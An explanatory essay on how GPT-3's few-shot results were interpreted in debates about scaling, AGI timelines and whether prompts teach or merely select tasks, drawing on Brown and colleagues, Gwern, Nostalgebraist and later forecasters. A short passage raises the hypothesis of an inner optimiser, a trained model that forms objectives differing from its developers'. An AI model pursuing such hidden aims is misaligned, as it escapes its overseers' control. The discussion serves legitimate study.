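# How the GPT-3 few-shot result was used in arguments about AI scaling, timelines and risk

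## What did the GPT-3 paper measure, and what did it say about learning?

GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, is a large language model, a neural network that continues text. OpenAI had not trained it for any particular task, but it could often translate a sentence, answer a trivia question or do a short sum after a user typed in a few worked examples. Larger models generally gained more from the examples than smaller ones did. People soon cited this finding, the few-shot result, in arguments well outside language processing. Some took it as evidence that bigger networks might be enough to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with roughly the range of human intellectual abilities), or that AGI would come sooner than they had thought. Some worried that training had produced a second learning process inside the model, which might acquire aims of its own. Sceptics answered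 that the model only used the examples to select among skills it already had.

All of these arguments rely on one paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, by Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), whose claims are more cautious than those of many people who cite it.

### Prompting and fine-tuning

A model like GPT-3 takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. During training, an algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and slightly adjusts the numbers inside the network, called weights or parameters, to make that token more probable. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The weights stay fixed after training. To write, the system picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

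The prompt is the text that a user gives the model to continue. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens at a time, or about 1,400 words.

In 2020, engineers usually adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning it. They collected thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples and trained the model further on them, which changed its weights and produced a specialised version. Few-shot prompting puts a handful of examples in the prompt without changing the weights.

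One of the paper's prompts is for correcting grammar. It opens with "I eated the purple berries", labelled as poor English input, followed by a corrected version labelled as good English output. More such pairs follow, and the prompt ends with a new poor English sentence, "Mary arranged for, in St. Louis, John to rent a house cheap", and the good English label with no text after it. A corrected sentence is the most likely continuation of this pattern, and GPT-3 produced "Mary arranged for John to rent a house in St. Louis". It fixed the word order but dropped the word "cheap", an error that Brown and colleagues point out.

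"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" classifies prompts by K, the number of worked examples they contain. Zero-shot prompts have only an instruction, one-shot prompts have one example, and few-shot prompts have as many as fit in the model's context window, typically 10 to 100. The paper's general term for the model's use of the prompt in this way is in-context learning.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on In-context Learning*, wrote the procedure down for tasks with a set of candidate answers Y = {y₁, …, yₘ}. An optional instruction I and k worked examples make up a context C = {I, s(x₁, y₁), …, s(xₖ, yₖ)}, where s turns a question and its answer into ordinary text. For a new question x, the model M gives each candidate a score f_M(yⱼ, C, x), in the simplest case the probability of that answer as the next piece of text. The prediction is the candidate with the highest score:

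ŷ = argmax f_M(yⱼ, C, x), taken over all yⱼ in Y.

Moving to a different task changes C and Y. M, with all its weights, stays as it was.

### The tests and their results

To measure the effect of model size, Brown and colleagues trained eight models ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The largest is the one called GPT-3. All eight have nearly the same architecture as GPT-2, OpenAI's previous model, and all trained on 300 billion tokens, mostly from filtered web pages, with the rest from books and Wikipedia.

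The team then tested the models on over two dozen existing datasets and several tasks of their own, in zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot conditions. For each test question, they drew K examples at random, usually from the dataset's training set, and put them in the prompt. Where they had a separate development set, they tried a few values of K on it and used the best, so the few-shot scores depend partly on labelled data outside the prompt. They never fine-tuned GPT-3, and the fine-tuned models they compared it with were other, smaller models.

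On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with a few. With a few examples, and using only its weights, it beat a fine-tuned system that could search an index of 21 million documents. Most of its score did not depend on the examples, which added about seven points. On other datasets, the share of the score that came from examples was very different.

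| Dataset | What the model must do | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Answer trivia questions | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| WebQuestions | Answer factual questions | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 | 45.5 |
| Natural Questions | Answer detailed factual questions | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 44.5 |
| LAMBADA | Supply the last word of a passage | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
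| Winogrande | Decide what a pronoun refers to | 70.2 | 73.2 | 77.7 | 84.6 |
| ARC (Challenge) | Answer school science questions | 51.4 | 53.2 | 51.5 | 78.5 |

*GPT-3's accuracy in per cent, from Brown and colleagues.*

Examples nearly tripled GPT-3's score on WebQuestions but barely changed its score on the science questions. Brown and colleagues suspect that the questions in WebQuestions, or the style of their answers, were unusual for the model, and that the examples let it adjust. LAMBADA shows more clearly how examples can help. Many continuations of a passage are good English, and the passage alone doesn't indicate that the answer must be exactly one word, but several fill-in-the-blank examples do. GPT-3 scored lower with one example than with none, although the zero-shot prompt also had a different format, so the scores are not directly comparable.

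Two charts most shaped how people remembered the paper. The first shows the average score on 42 benchmarks for each model size. The zero-shot average rises steadily as models grow and the few-shot average rises faster, so the gap between them widens. The second plots accuracy on a single task, removing stray symbols from a word, against the number of examples in the prompt. The curves are steeper for larger models, meaning each added example helped them more.

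Brown and colleagues qualify both charts. They warn that the 42-benchmark average is not "a rigorous or meaningful benchmark in itself", and they call the results on the symbol puzzle particularly striking but add that the same general trends hold for most of their tasks. They are also inconsistent about how firmly they interpret the widening gap. In the body of the paper they describe it as "perhaps suggesting" that larger models are better meta-learners, but in the chart's caption they describe it as "demonstrating" that larger models are better at in-context learning.

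In the post *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*, the pseudonymous machine-learning practitioner Nostalgebraist objected that the average hides large differences between tasks, and that on many of them few-shot scores show no clear upward trend with model size. A peer reviewer for NeurIPS 2020, a machine-learning conference, asked whether the gains would continue in a model a thousand times larger, and whether the flattening of the curve as the number of examples (K) rose meant that examples stopped helping at around 100. The GPT-3 paper has no data on either point. It does show the model's error at predicting text falling smoothly as training computation grows, close to the trend found in earlier work, but this does not guarantee that scores on any given task will rise smoothly.

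Scores on some tasks barely improved. WiC gives the model two sentences and asks whether a word has the same meaning in both. GPT-3 scored 49.4% with examples, where guessing yields 50%, and none of the phrasings the team tried did much better. On ANLI, a dataset of deliberately difficult questions about whether one sentence follows from another, few-shot GPT-3 scored 36.8%, 34.0% and 40.2% in the three rounds, against about 33% for guessing. Only the third round showed what Brown and colleagues call "signs of life". They note that both datasets require comparing two pieces of text, which may be hard for a model that processes text in only one direction. The wording of the prompt may also have mattered. A commenter under Nostalgebraist's post reported that someone had since closed half the gap on WiC with a better prompt and no fine-tuning. A chance-level score under one set of prompts is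 therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

Another worry is that GPT-3's training data included the test questions. The team had tried to remove overlapping text from the data, but a bug left some of it in, and retraining would have cost too much. Instead, they removed from each benchmark any question that shared a long enough run of words with the training data, and scored the model again. Most scores hardly changed; TriviaQA, for example, went from 71.2% to 71.3%. The team marked two datasets, PIQA and Winograd, as doubtful, and left out several others that were almost entirely in the training data. Leaked answers do not look like the main explanation for the results.

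### Learning a task or recognising it

Brown and colleagues describe the effect of the examples in a prompt as meta-learning, or learning to learn, which they divide into two loops. The outer loop is ordinary training, which is slow and changes the weights. Text on the web often contains small tasks that repeat within a passage, such as a run of sums or a list of words with their translations, and a model that picks up the pattern partway through will predict the rest better. Training therefore improves the model's ability to pick up patterns, even though this isn't an explicit goal. The inner loop runs when someone uses the model, and its effects last only as long as the prompt. As GPT-3 processes the prompt, information from the examples enters its activations, the temporary values it computes to make each prediction, and affects its output.

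*When Context Sticks* (2026) credits the GPT-3 paper with the modern view of in-context learning as two such loops. But this view does not specify what happens in the inner loop. The model could reach a correct answer by working out a rule it did not have before (task learning), or by using the examples to identify the intended task from among those it learned in training (task recognition).

Brown and colleagues knew this and said so in the paper's first footnote. Their terms, they write there, are meant to "remain agnostic" on whether the model learns new tasks from scratch or recognises patterns from its training, and "meta-learning" covers both. They return to the matter in their section on limitations, where they list the ambiguity as an open problem and set out a range of possibilities:

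- the examples in the prompt are of just the kind that the model met in training;
- the task is familiar but its format is new;
- the model adapts to a particular style of a general task, such as answering questions;
- the model learns a skill entirely anew.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" says that the extent to which GPT-3 learns a task from the prompt, rather than recognising it from training, may vary from task to task. It suggests that unscrambling words and using invented ones are especially likely to be learned from the prompt. Translation must be learned in training, because a few dozen sentence pairs in a prompt could not contain a whole language. The paper adds that it is unclear which skills people learn from scratch, and that recognising tasks reliably would itself be an advance.

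Later uses of the term were often less careful. Dong and colleagues say that they follow Brown and colleagues, but they define in-context learning as a paradigm that allows models "to learn tasks given only a few examples", which leaves out recognition. *When Context Sticks* repeats that wording. According to *Nested Learning* (2025), the original idea applied to any language model, but later formal work limited it to transformers trained on next-token prediction. Some theorists have kept the older distinction. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) analyses picking the right task from the prompt separately from performing well on tasks absent from training. It finds that giving unusual cases more weight in the training data improves task selection but, when data are limited, harms performance on the absent tasks.

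The gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores widens as models get larger, but this alone doesn't show why. Larger models might be better at learning from examples, and they might also have more existing skills for the examples to elicit.

### The authors' forecast and their readers' conclusions

Brown and colleagues also write that "scaling pure self-supervised prediction is likely to hit limits", which might already be close, and that another approach will probably have to supplement it. They give three reasons. Their training method gives every token equal weight, whether or not it matters. Useful systems such as virtual assistants may need to take actions towards a goal as well as predict text. And a model trained only on text lacks a great deal of context about the physical world. They suggest using human judgements to learn what the training should aim for, adding images, and fine-tuning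 with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for what it does. They conclude that very large language models may be "an important ingredient" of general language systems.

Researchers received the paper warmly, but with some reservations. NeurIPS (2020) gave it one of three Best Paper Awards, and the committee called the finding "a very surprising result". One reviewer pointed out that GPT-2 had already used the same method, and another complained that the media were treating GPT-3 as general artificial intelligence.

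Other readers drew three kinds of conclusions about the future of AI, which are easy to confuse. The boldest is that scale is enough. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay by the pseudonymous Gwern, stressed that nobody had designed GPT-3 for meta-learning, yet it appeared once the model and its data were large enough. If that pattern continues, simple networks might become generally intelligent through growth alone. This conclusion contradicts the GPT-3 paper's forecast and depends on the missing abilities also appearing with scale.

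The claim that AGI is near is about timing, and is separate from the claim that scale is enough to build it. Someone can believe AGI is near and still think it requires further inventions, if they expect those inventions soon. Someone who thinks scale is enough may still expect the necessary computers to take decades. One commenter on Nostalgebraist's post raised their probability of transformative AI in less than five years from about 20% to 30%. They said this wasn't a big change in their credences, although their gut feeling had changed.

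An inner optimiser is a trained model that runs its own optimisation process towards some objective, which may differ from the one its developers trained it on. The conclusion that one has formed is a claim about what training produced inside the network, whatever the network's size or date. If GPT-3's inner loop learns, then ordinary training has built a learning process that no programmer wrote, and it is reasonable to ask what objective that process has. If the loop only recognises tasks, the few-shot result gives much less support to worries about inner optimisers.

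## Why did it persuade some people that scale was enough and AGI was near?

GPT-3 surprised Gwern, who made the best-known early case for both conclusions. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* he writes that he had thought the gains from size would be fading by about 100 billion weights, and that it might then be hard to justify building anything bigger. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, and the gains had not faded.

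### Gwern's argument

He starts from the model's error at predicting the next token, which researchers call the loss and which falls along a smooth curve as training computation grows. For the GPT-3 family the curve is

L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048),

where L is the loss and C is the computation in petaflop/s-days. (One petaflop/s-day is what a computer gets through in a day at a thousand trillion operations a second.) GPT-3 used 3,640 of them, which gives a loss of 1.73. The exponent is small, so ten times the computation takes only about a tenth off the loss. But the curve showed no sign of levelling off, and Gwern extended it: a thousand times more computation would bring the loss down to about 1.24.

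Gwern also says that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, and asks what another 30% reduction would bring. He seems to have mixed units in the comparison. He calculated GPT-2's loss as 3.3 using a base-2 logarithm, but OpenAI's curve uses natural logarithms, which would make it about 2.3. The reduction from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was then closer to a quarter, though only roughly, because OpenAI measured the two models on different text. If anything, this helps his argument, because the further reduction he asks about would be about as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

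Gwern argues that a model that predicted text as well as people do would have had to learn something like common sense. A network first learns spelling and common phrases, which removes most of the error. The remaining errors are rare and difficult to fix, such as bringing back a character who died ten sentences ago or having ice cream melt in a freezer. Knowing which pronoun goes with a name saves less than 0.02 bits per character. Gwern says he had found this argument "logically impeccable" but unconvincing, because a method can work in principle and still need more text or more computers than the world contains.

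GPT-3's few-shot result suggested that scale could be enough in practice. Many researchers had believed that meta-learning would need special machinery, and GPT-3 had none. Gwern uses arithmetic to explain how this could happen. Early in training, the easiest way to predict sums is to memorise them. As more sums appear, the memorised table grows until it takes more room than a procedure for adding, and training then favours the procedure. He thinks the same happens with tasks. Once the text contains enough of them, a general method for picking up a task takes less room than a separate method for each. He cites parallels such as a robot hand that OpenAI trained on huge numbers of randomly varied simulations, which learned to adjust to its surroundings as it ran. On this view, the rest of intelligence might emerge in the same way.

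Gwern turned this theory of intelligence into a forecast by considering what larger models would cost. GPT-3 cost around $5 million to train, according to the estimate he used, and took only about twice as much computation as AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from the company DeepMind. He estimated that a model with trillions of weights would cost $10 million to $100 million, which a government or a large company could easily afford.

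The few-shot result is only part of why some people were persuaded that scale was enough and AGI was near. The argument also relied on GPT-3's loss curve and price, which would have been the same even if examples in the prompt had done nothing.

Gwern also says that most AI researchers did not see GPT-3 coming and did not revise their views when it arrived. He thinks they would make the same calming statements about AI risk whether the scaling hypothesis were true or false, so he calls those statements "meaningless". It is true that a remark someone would make in either case is evidence for neither, but discounting it gives no reason to think the risk is high. Gwern also doesn't show that any particular expert would have said the same thing regardless. He had himself expected the curve to bend. He knows of nobody who predicted in numbers that these abilities would appear where they did, though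 he credits a few people, including Hans Moravec and Ilya Sutskever, with having been right about the direction.

### The step that rests on GPT-2 and GPT-3

Nostalgebraist, who had criticised the GPT-3 paper's charts, tried to write down what enthusiasts such as Gwern were assuming. The result was an unfinished essay, *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), which reconstructs the argument in four steps:

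1. More computation and data will keep lowering the loss. This takes no new ideas, so somebody will do it.
2. The loss could go on falling until the model has found every pattern in text, however hard.
3. A model that had found every pattern would have a large share of all human abilities. It could not predict an advanced mathematics textbook, for instance, unless it could write one.
4. The loss falls fast enough, at sizes people can afford, to make models meaningfully smarter.

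Nostalgebraist accepts every step of this argument except the last. AGI could be hopelessly far off even if the other steps are true, because a noticeable gain in intelligence might take a hundred more tenfold increases in computation rather than one. The abilities that matter might also depend on the last small part of the loss, where differences are too small to measure.

According to Nostalgebraist, the enthusiasts' only evidence that affordable increases in scale would produce intelligence was that GPT-3 was smarter than GPT-2, a model less than a hundredth of its size. Their claim about all further scaling therefore rested on one comparison between two models.

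Nostalgebraist doubted even the comparison, and thought few-shot scores were a poor measure of ability, for reasons that are part of the dispute over what the examples do. Nostalgebraist thought impressions were no better, because people tend to be amazed by the first model they use and to credit its size, and GPT-2 could already do much of what amazed GPT-3's users. Nostalgebraist ran a blogging bot on a series of models, from 774 million weights to 6.1 billion, and could hardly tell each model from the one before, although there was a difference between the smallest and the largest. Training might explain this, because it penalises a model most for its worst predictions, so a larger model improves a little at everything and seldom masters one thing suddenly.

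This led to the prediction that larger models would be very useful but "banal". They would not be smart in any way that GPT-3, or really even GPT-2, was not, and their attempts at abstract reasoning would achieve little.

Parts of the case were already weakening when Nostalgebraist published the draft in November 2021. Nostalgebraist warned that they no longer fully supported some of it, and added a note about BIG-Bench, a large collection of hard and varied tests. Its organisers had shown early results for four tasks. Scores on two rose smoothly with model size, while scores on the other two jumped suddenly at around 100 billion weights. A reader later added that scores for PaLM, an even larger Google model, seemed to jump on about a quarter of the BIG-Bench tasks.

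### Could anyone have predicted it?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two longtime AI risk researchers, disagreed about GPT-3 in a 2021 discussion of how abruptly AI would advance. Christiano saw it as a fairly ordinary step along existing trends. Yudkowsky objected that the trends predicted the loss, but nobody had said in advance what a model with that loss would be able to do.

On this point Gwern is close to Yudkowsky. He finds it striking how regularly the loss falls, but admits he cannot say which abilities the next reduction will bring. Nostalgebraist is closer to Christiano, and points out that the benefit from examples grew gradually with model size, as did nearly everything else, with arithmetic the one exception.

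They may both be right. Someone who had Brown and colleagues' scores for the smaller models could have guessed roughly where the largest would land, but only after thinking to measure few-shot performance and believing that it mattered. Scaling laws do not help with either of those steps, and a timeline depends on both. A company can use scaling laws to forecast the loss of a model it has not built, but turning that forecast into a date for AGI requires knowing which abilities go with which loss, and in 2020 nobody knew that. This also weakens the case for having been confident that AGI was far away.

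### Who changed their forecasts, and why

The LessWrong writer orthonormal drew one of the boldest conclusions, that AGI might be "zero more cognitive breakthroughs" away, but gave no date for its arrival. (LessWrong is a forum where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place.)

Alex Irpan, a machine-learning researcher who works on robotics, gave dates for AGI in *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up* (Irpan, 2020). Irpan defined AGI as a system that matches or exceeds people at 95% or more of economically valuable work, and compared a new forecast with one from 2015. Irpan (2024) revised the forecast again.

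| Forecast made in | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2045 | 2050 | 2070 |
| 2020 | 2035 | 2045 | 2070 |
| 2024 | 2028 | 2045 | 2070 |

*Irpan's forecasts for AGI.*

GPT-3 prompted Irpan's 2020 post but accounts for little of the change in its predicted dates for AGI. Irpan had already moved the dates before people began playing with the model, and says that GPT-3 alone would not justify a radical revision. Part of the shift was a correction for having been too sure in 2015, and part came from better research tools. Irpan had also expected a shortage of human-labelled data to stall progress, since a model ten times larger might need 4 to 50 times as much data, but methods that learn from unlabelled data were improving faster than expected. GPT-3, which learned from raw web text, was one example. Irpan also raised the share of progress credited to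 computing power from 50% to 65%. The post's reasoning does not use GPT-3's few-shot scores. Irpan was most impressed by the demonstrations, above all a tool that turned a description of a web page into code.

A commenter on LessWrong moved much further, from a 50% chance of human-level AGI within 40 years to a 50% chance within 10. That discussion was about GPT-3's writing samples, and participants also mentioned the estimated training cost of $4.6 million and how much the model had improved between 13 billion and 175 billion weights. Another participant was most struck by a series of Harry Potter parodies, because GPT-3 had worked out from the prompt that each should be in a different author's style. Few-shot tests measure something close to this, so it is hard to separate the samples completely from few-shot ability. A third participant felt a surge of alarm, then decided that GPT-3 was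 about what they should have expected after GPT-2.

In a 2020 report, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, put the median date for transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact like that of the Industrial Revolution, at about 2050. She based this mainly on estimates of how much computation it would take to train such a system and how fast computing was getting cheaper. In 2022 she revised the median to about 2040, after settling on a somewhat lower bar for "transformative" and seeing deep learning keep improving with scale. One of her reasons was almost the reverse of the few-shot argument, because she had come to think that AI might transform the world without being especially good at meta-learning.

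The combined forecast date for AGI on Metaculus, a site where volunteers predict future events, also moved earlier after GPT-3 and later moved back. The forecast is a median of many people's guesses and does not include their reasons, so it cannot show how the few-shot result affected those guesses.

Of these people, only orthonormal and perhaps the LessWrong commenters seem to have reacted mainly to what GPT-3 did with a prompt. Irpan and Cotra gave more weight to computing and the overall trend of progress.

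### Can a long prompt replace experience?

Since 2025, people have cited the few-shot result again in a new argument about timelines. GPT-3 did not retain its examples after the prompt ended, whereas an employee remembers what they learn and improves over months. If AGI has to do that too, learning from the prompt may be a first step towards it or the wrong kind of learning altogether.

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, objected early on that a model's weights stay fixed while it reads a prompt, so it never permanently learns what it works out there. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) came to a similar view after spending over a hundred hours on tools that used models to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays. He rated the models five out of ten at these jobs, but he couldn't get them to improve the way his human editors had. He compared prompting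 to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and handing written notes to the next one. He said a model picks up his taste during a session but loses it when the session ends, and a written summary preserves too little of it. He gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied under the essay that he thought Patel was treating a difference of degree as a difference of kind. He argued that people learn at work largely by noticing what went well and adjusting, and that reinforcement learning does something similar. Current models were worse at judging their own work and needed more practice for each improvement, but they were getting better in both respects. Greenblatt also thought it plausible that lasting learning would grow out of in-context learning. Another reply came from a co-author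 of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, who expected models to gain the missing ability by the end of 2028 because AI would by then be speeding up AI research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz responded to the essay in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, and was also less sceptical than Patel on many of its points.

Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the GPT-3 paper and now runs the AI company Anthropic, discussed in-context learning with Patel in a February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He called it real learning, though a little weaker and shorter-lived than what people do on the job. By then models could take in about a million tokens at once, which a person would need days or weeks to read. GPT-3's limit was 2,048. A new programmer might take six months to get to know a company's code, whereas a model can be given the code in its prompt. Amodei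 thought in-context learning and the broad knowledge from training might together be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". Anthropic was also working on lasting learning, and he saw a good chance of solving it within a year or two.

Patel replied that programming is a special case, because the code serves as a written memory, which most jobs lack. Users also report that models get worse as the prompt grows very long. Amodei regards that as an engineering problem, which arises when a company trains a model on shorter texts than it later has to handle. Arithmetic supports his view, at least for work that consists of text. At 30,000 tokens a day, a prompt of 15 million tokens would hold 500 days of experience. But the model may not be able to use that experience. That depends on whether it can learn something really new from a prompt.

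Patel raised another objection in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. AI companies were paying for special training environments to teach models to use a web browser or build a spreadsheet, which he argued would be pointless if the models were about to learn such things by themselves. Amodei answered in the interview that the aim is breadth. GPT-2 began to generalise once its training text was varied enough, and he expects the same from varied practice tasks. Still, the spending is hard to reconcile with the view that in-context learning is already enough.

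Gwern also expected scale to lead to lasting learning. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), he predicted that it would simply happen once developers let models keep training while in use. In a note added in 2025, he says that research still supports this prediction but that such training is "not used in practice yet".

### The forecasts now, and what later progress can show

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He still does not share Amodei's view of prompts. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he repeated that current models lack basic learning abilities and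 are less productive as a result. His new forecast instead relies on AI automating AI research, so that several years of progress happen in one. The *AI 2027* author had made much the same argument against him the year before.

Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, which aims to automate all work, has one of the longer timelines. In the debate that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040, but even his timeline has shortened. In the earlier discussion *AI Timelines*, his median for AI that could do 99% of fully remote jobs was 40 years away, compared with 13 for Cotra and 4 for Kokotajlo.

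The enthusiasts of 2020 were right that much larger models would be worth building, but the systems that changed these forecasts are more than larger copies of GPT-3. After training them to predict text, developers now train them with reinforcement learning, let them reason at length before they answer, and give them tools such as a web browser or a place to run code.

Irpan gives an example of how much such additions can matter. In 2020, Irpan guessed that getting a next-word predictor to act on a user's intentions would be far harder than it sounded. OpenAI then made the simple change of fine-tuning a model with 1.5 billion weights on examples of people's instructions being carried out, and it did better than the plain model with 175 billion weights, which was about a hundred times larger. Irpan concludes that something very important was happening at scale, and that exploiting it took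 fewer new ideas than expected.

Whether later progress supports the scaling hypothesis depends on how broadly one states it. Amodei says he has believed since 2017 that what matters is a lot of computation, broad data and a goal that training can keep pushing towards, which reinforcement learning supplies just as text prediction does. The later progress fits this broad version. Gwern, too, imagined in 2020 that a text model would become one part of a system that also learns by acting. The later progress gives much less support to the narrower claim that predicting text would be enough if the model were large enough. Ilya Sutskever, whom Gwern had cited as a believer in scale, said in November 2025 that the age of scaling had run from 2020 to 2025 and that another age of research was beginning.

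Nostalgebraist's prediction is hard to judge for the same reason. It was wrong about where language models were heading. Their abstract reasoning has since achieved a great deal, and progress in mathematics and other fields with checkable answers was a main reason Patel changed his mind. But Nostalgebraist was writing about bigger text predictors, and today's systems were also trained on problems whose answers a computer could check. A fairer test would be to take a model of today's size, trained only to predict text written by people, and prompt it the way Brown and colleagues prompted GPT-3.

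## Do the examples teach the model a task, or tell it which task to do?

GPT-3's BLEU score for translating French into English rose from 21.2 with no examples to 39.2 with 64. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The examples cannot have taught the model French, as Brown and colleagues accept, so they must have helped in some other way. Nostalgebraist thought the same of virtually every result in the GPT-3 paper, because a model could learn grammar, common sense and trivia from a large part of the web, but not from 10 to 100 examples.

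### The sceptical case

If the examples were teaching GPT-3 something, giving it more of them should have helped more. One of the paper's few charts on this point shows GPT-3's score on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tests, with up to 32 examples per test. The score rises with the first example, but Nostalgebraist's 2020 post describes the results after that as "a pretty flat line".

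Brown and colleagues describe the same curve as a steady improvement. They compare GPT-3 with BERT, a much smaller Google model that engineers fine-tune for each task. One version of BERT had trained on about 500,000 extra labelled examples before training on SuperGLUE's own. Those extra examples helped BERT about as much as going from one example to eight helped GPT-3. So the curve does rise after the first example, though the chart has no error bars. The score could have risen because the further examples taught GPT-3 the task, or only because they made the request clearer.

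The arithmetic tests puzzled Nostalgebraist more. The prompts contained 50 solved sums, but someone who can already add doesn't need 50 examples of addition. The fiftieth adds almost no information to the first 49, unless the model has to rule out some strange system that agrees with addition 98% of the time. If GPT-3 had learned ordinary arithmetic in training, the examples should hardly matter. They would matter if it had a general ability to pick up formal systems, including made-up arithmetics in which the plus sign means something else. That ability would be astonishing in a language model, and Nostalgebraist doubted that the GPT-3 team believed they had found it.

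Nostalgebraist also compared GPT-3 with BERT-Large, a model about 500 times smaller. GPT-3 averaged 71.8 on SuperGLUE with 32 examples per task, and a fine-tuned BERT-Large averaged 69.0. In the 2021 sequel, Nostalgebraist argued that either GPT-3 was far more capable than its few-shot scores could show, or its extra size had added hardly any intelligence. BERT-Large was trained on 125,000 labelled examples, so it may have learned some of the skill from them. Nostalgebraist answered that some of these datasets contain only a few hundred examples, and that BERT can manage with 10 to 100 given enough engineering effort. A note added in November 2021 points to a newer way of adapting GPT models that made them competitive with BERT models of similar size on SuperGLUE. This suggests that GPT models could do more than ordinary prompts had shown.

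The sequel's most useful point is that a few-shot score mixes two abilities, guessing what the prompt's author wants and doing it. Roughly,

score = r × a,

where r is the share of questions on which the model attempts the right task and a is its accuracy when it does. Suppose a small model attempts the right task half the time and gets 60% of those attempts right. It scores 30%. A larger model that attempts it 90% of the time, with no better accuracy, scores 54%. Anyone who reads the score as a measure of skill will think the larger model is much better at the task.

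### Sums and scrambled words

Brown and colleagues designed some of their tests to be unlike anything in the training text. The results varied considerably by task.

| Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply two-digit numbers | 19.8 | 27.4 | 29.2 |
| Add four-digit numbers | 4.0 | 14.0 | 25.5 |
| Remove symbols inserted between a word's letters | 8.26 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
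| Restore a word whose letters have been cycled round | 3.66 | 21.7 | 37.9 |
| Restore a word spelled backwards | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

*GPT-3's accuracy in per cent, from Brown and colleagues. Few-shot prompts contained 50 examples for the sums and 100 for the words.*

GPT-3 got about a fifth of the multiplications right with no examples. Fifty examples added 9.4 points, and 7.6 of those came with the first. We would expect this if the model had learned to multiply, badly, during training and the example only confirmed which task to do. The results for removing symbols look more like learning from the examples. GPT-3 could rarely do this task from an instruction alone, but one example added 37 points and the other 99 added 22. Brown and colleagues write that the model "really does appear to learn these tasks at test time", because it could not do them without examples and such puzzles are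 unlikely to occur in training text.

Neither pattern is conclusive. A very low zero-shot score can mean that the model lacks the skill or that the instruction didn't get the model to use it. Web pages contain many words broken up by stray punctuation, so GPT-3 may have been able to read such words before it saw any examples. The team's search for leaked test questions can't settle this, because it ignored all characters except letters.

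The arithmetic results are ambiguous too. GPT-3 added two-digit numbers perfectly in the few-shot test, so it had presumably learned what addition was, yet more than half of its improvement on four-digit sums came after the first example. This may be because a model trained on people's writing learns to reproduce their mistakes, as Nostalgebraist points out, and 50 correct sums in a row suggest that the next answer should be correct too.

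GPT-3 could not reverse the spelling of words even when given a hundred examples, although the rule is simple. It processes tokens rather than letters, which makes tasks involving individual letters hard. On this task, at least, examples could not make up for an ability the model lacked.

Brown and colleagues also checked whether GPT-3 had memorised the answers to its arithmetic problems. They searched the training data for the 2,000 three-digit additions in their test, written with either a plus sign or the word "plus", and found 17. For subtraction, they found 2 out of 2,000. GPT-3 got 80.2% of the additions right, and its mistakes included forgetting to carry a one, as a person might. The search would have missed problems written in other ways, but memorised answers are a poor explanation for that score. It is still quite possible that GPT-3 learned the procedure in training and the examples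 only prompted it to use it.

The invented-word test is different because the prompt gives GPT-3 information it cannot have had before. The team defined a made-up word, such as "Gigamuru" for a Japanese musical instrument, and asked for a sentence using it. The paper prints six cases, but a person wrote the first answer as an example, so only five are GPT-3's. All five are plausible, though "screeghed at each other", from a verb meaning to swing a sword at something, is a little awkward. The team did not discard or retry any. Nostalgebraist found this test more remarkable than most of the paper and could not understand why nobody had run it on a larger sample. Using a newly defined word is a familiar exercise, so the trials show GPT-3 applying an old skill to new information, but five sentences are too few to show how reliably it does so.

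### Rewording the prompt

If examples only make the request clearer, better wording should be able to replace them. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, tested this on French-to-English translation. They used two of the smaller GPT-3 models, whose exact sizes OpenAI had not disclosed. Their simplest prompt contained only the names of the two languages, each followed by a colon, and the French sentence. On the larger model, it scored 33.3 with no examples and 33.4 with ten. A prompt in the style of the GPT-3 paper scored 18.7 with no examples and 27.9 with ten, so most of the apparent learning from examples disappeared once the wording improved.

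Adding a single example to the simple prompt lowered its score to 27.6. The model sometimes treated the example and the new sentence as parts of one story.

Reynolds and McDonell conclude that few-shot examples often work by locating a task the model has already learned. Their evidence for translation is good but has limits. OpenAI had reported a score of 38.3 with its 64-example prompt, higher than any score Reynolds and McDonell got on what they believed was the same model. They also could not reproduce OpenAI's one-example score. They say that rewording helped with many of the GPT-3 paper's other weak zero-shot prompts too, especially for answering questions, but they measured only translation.

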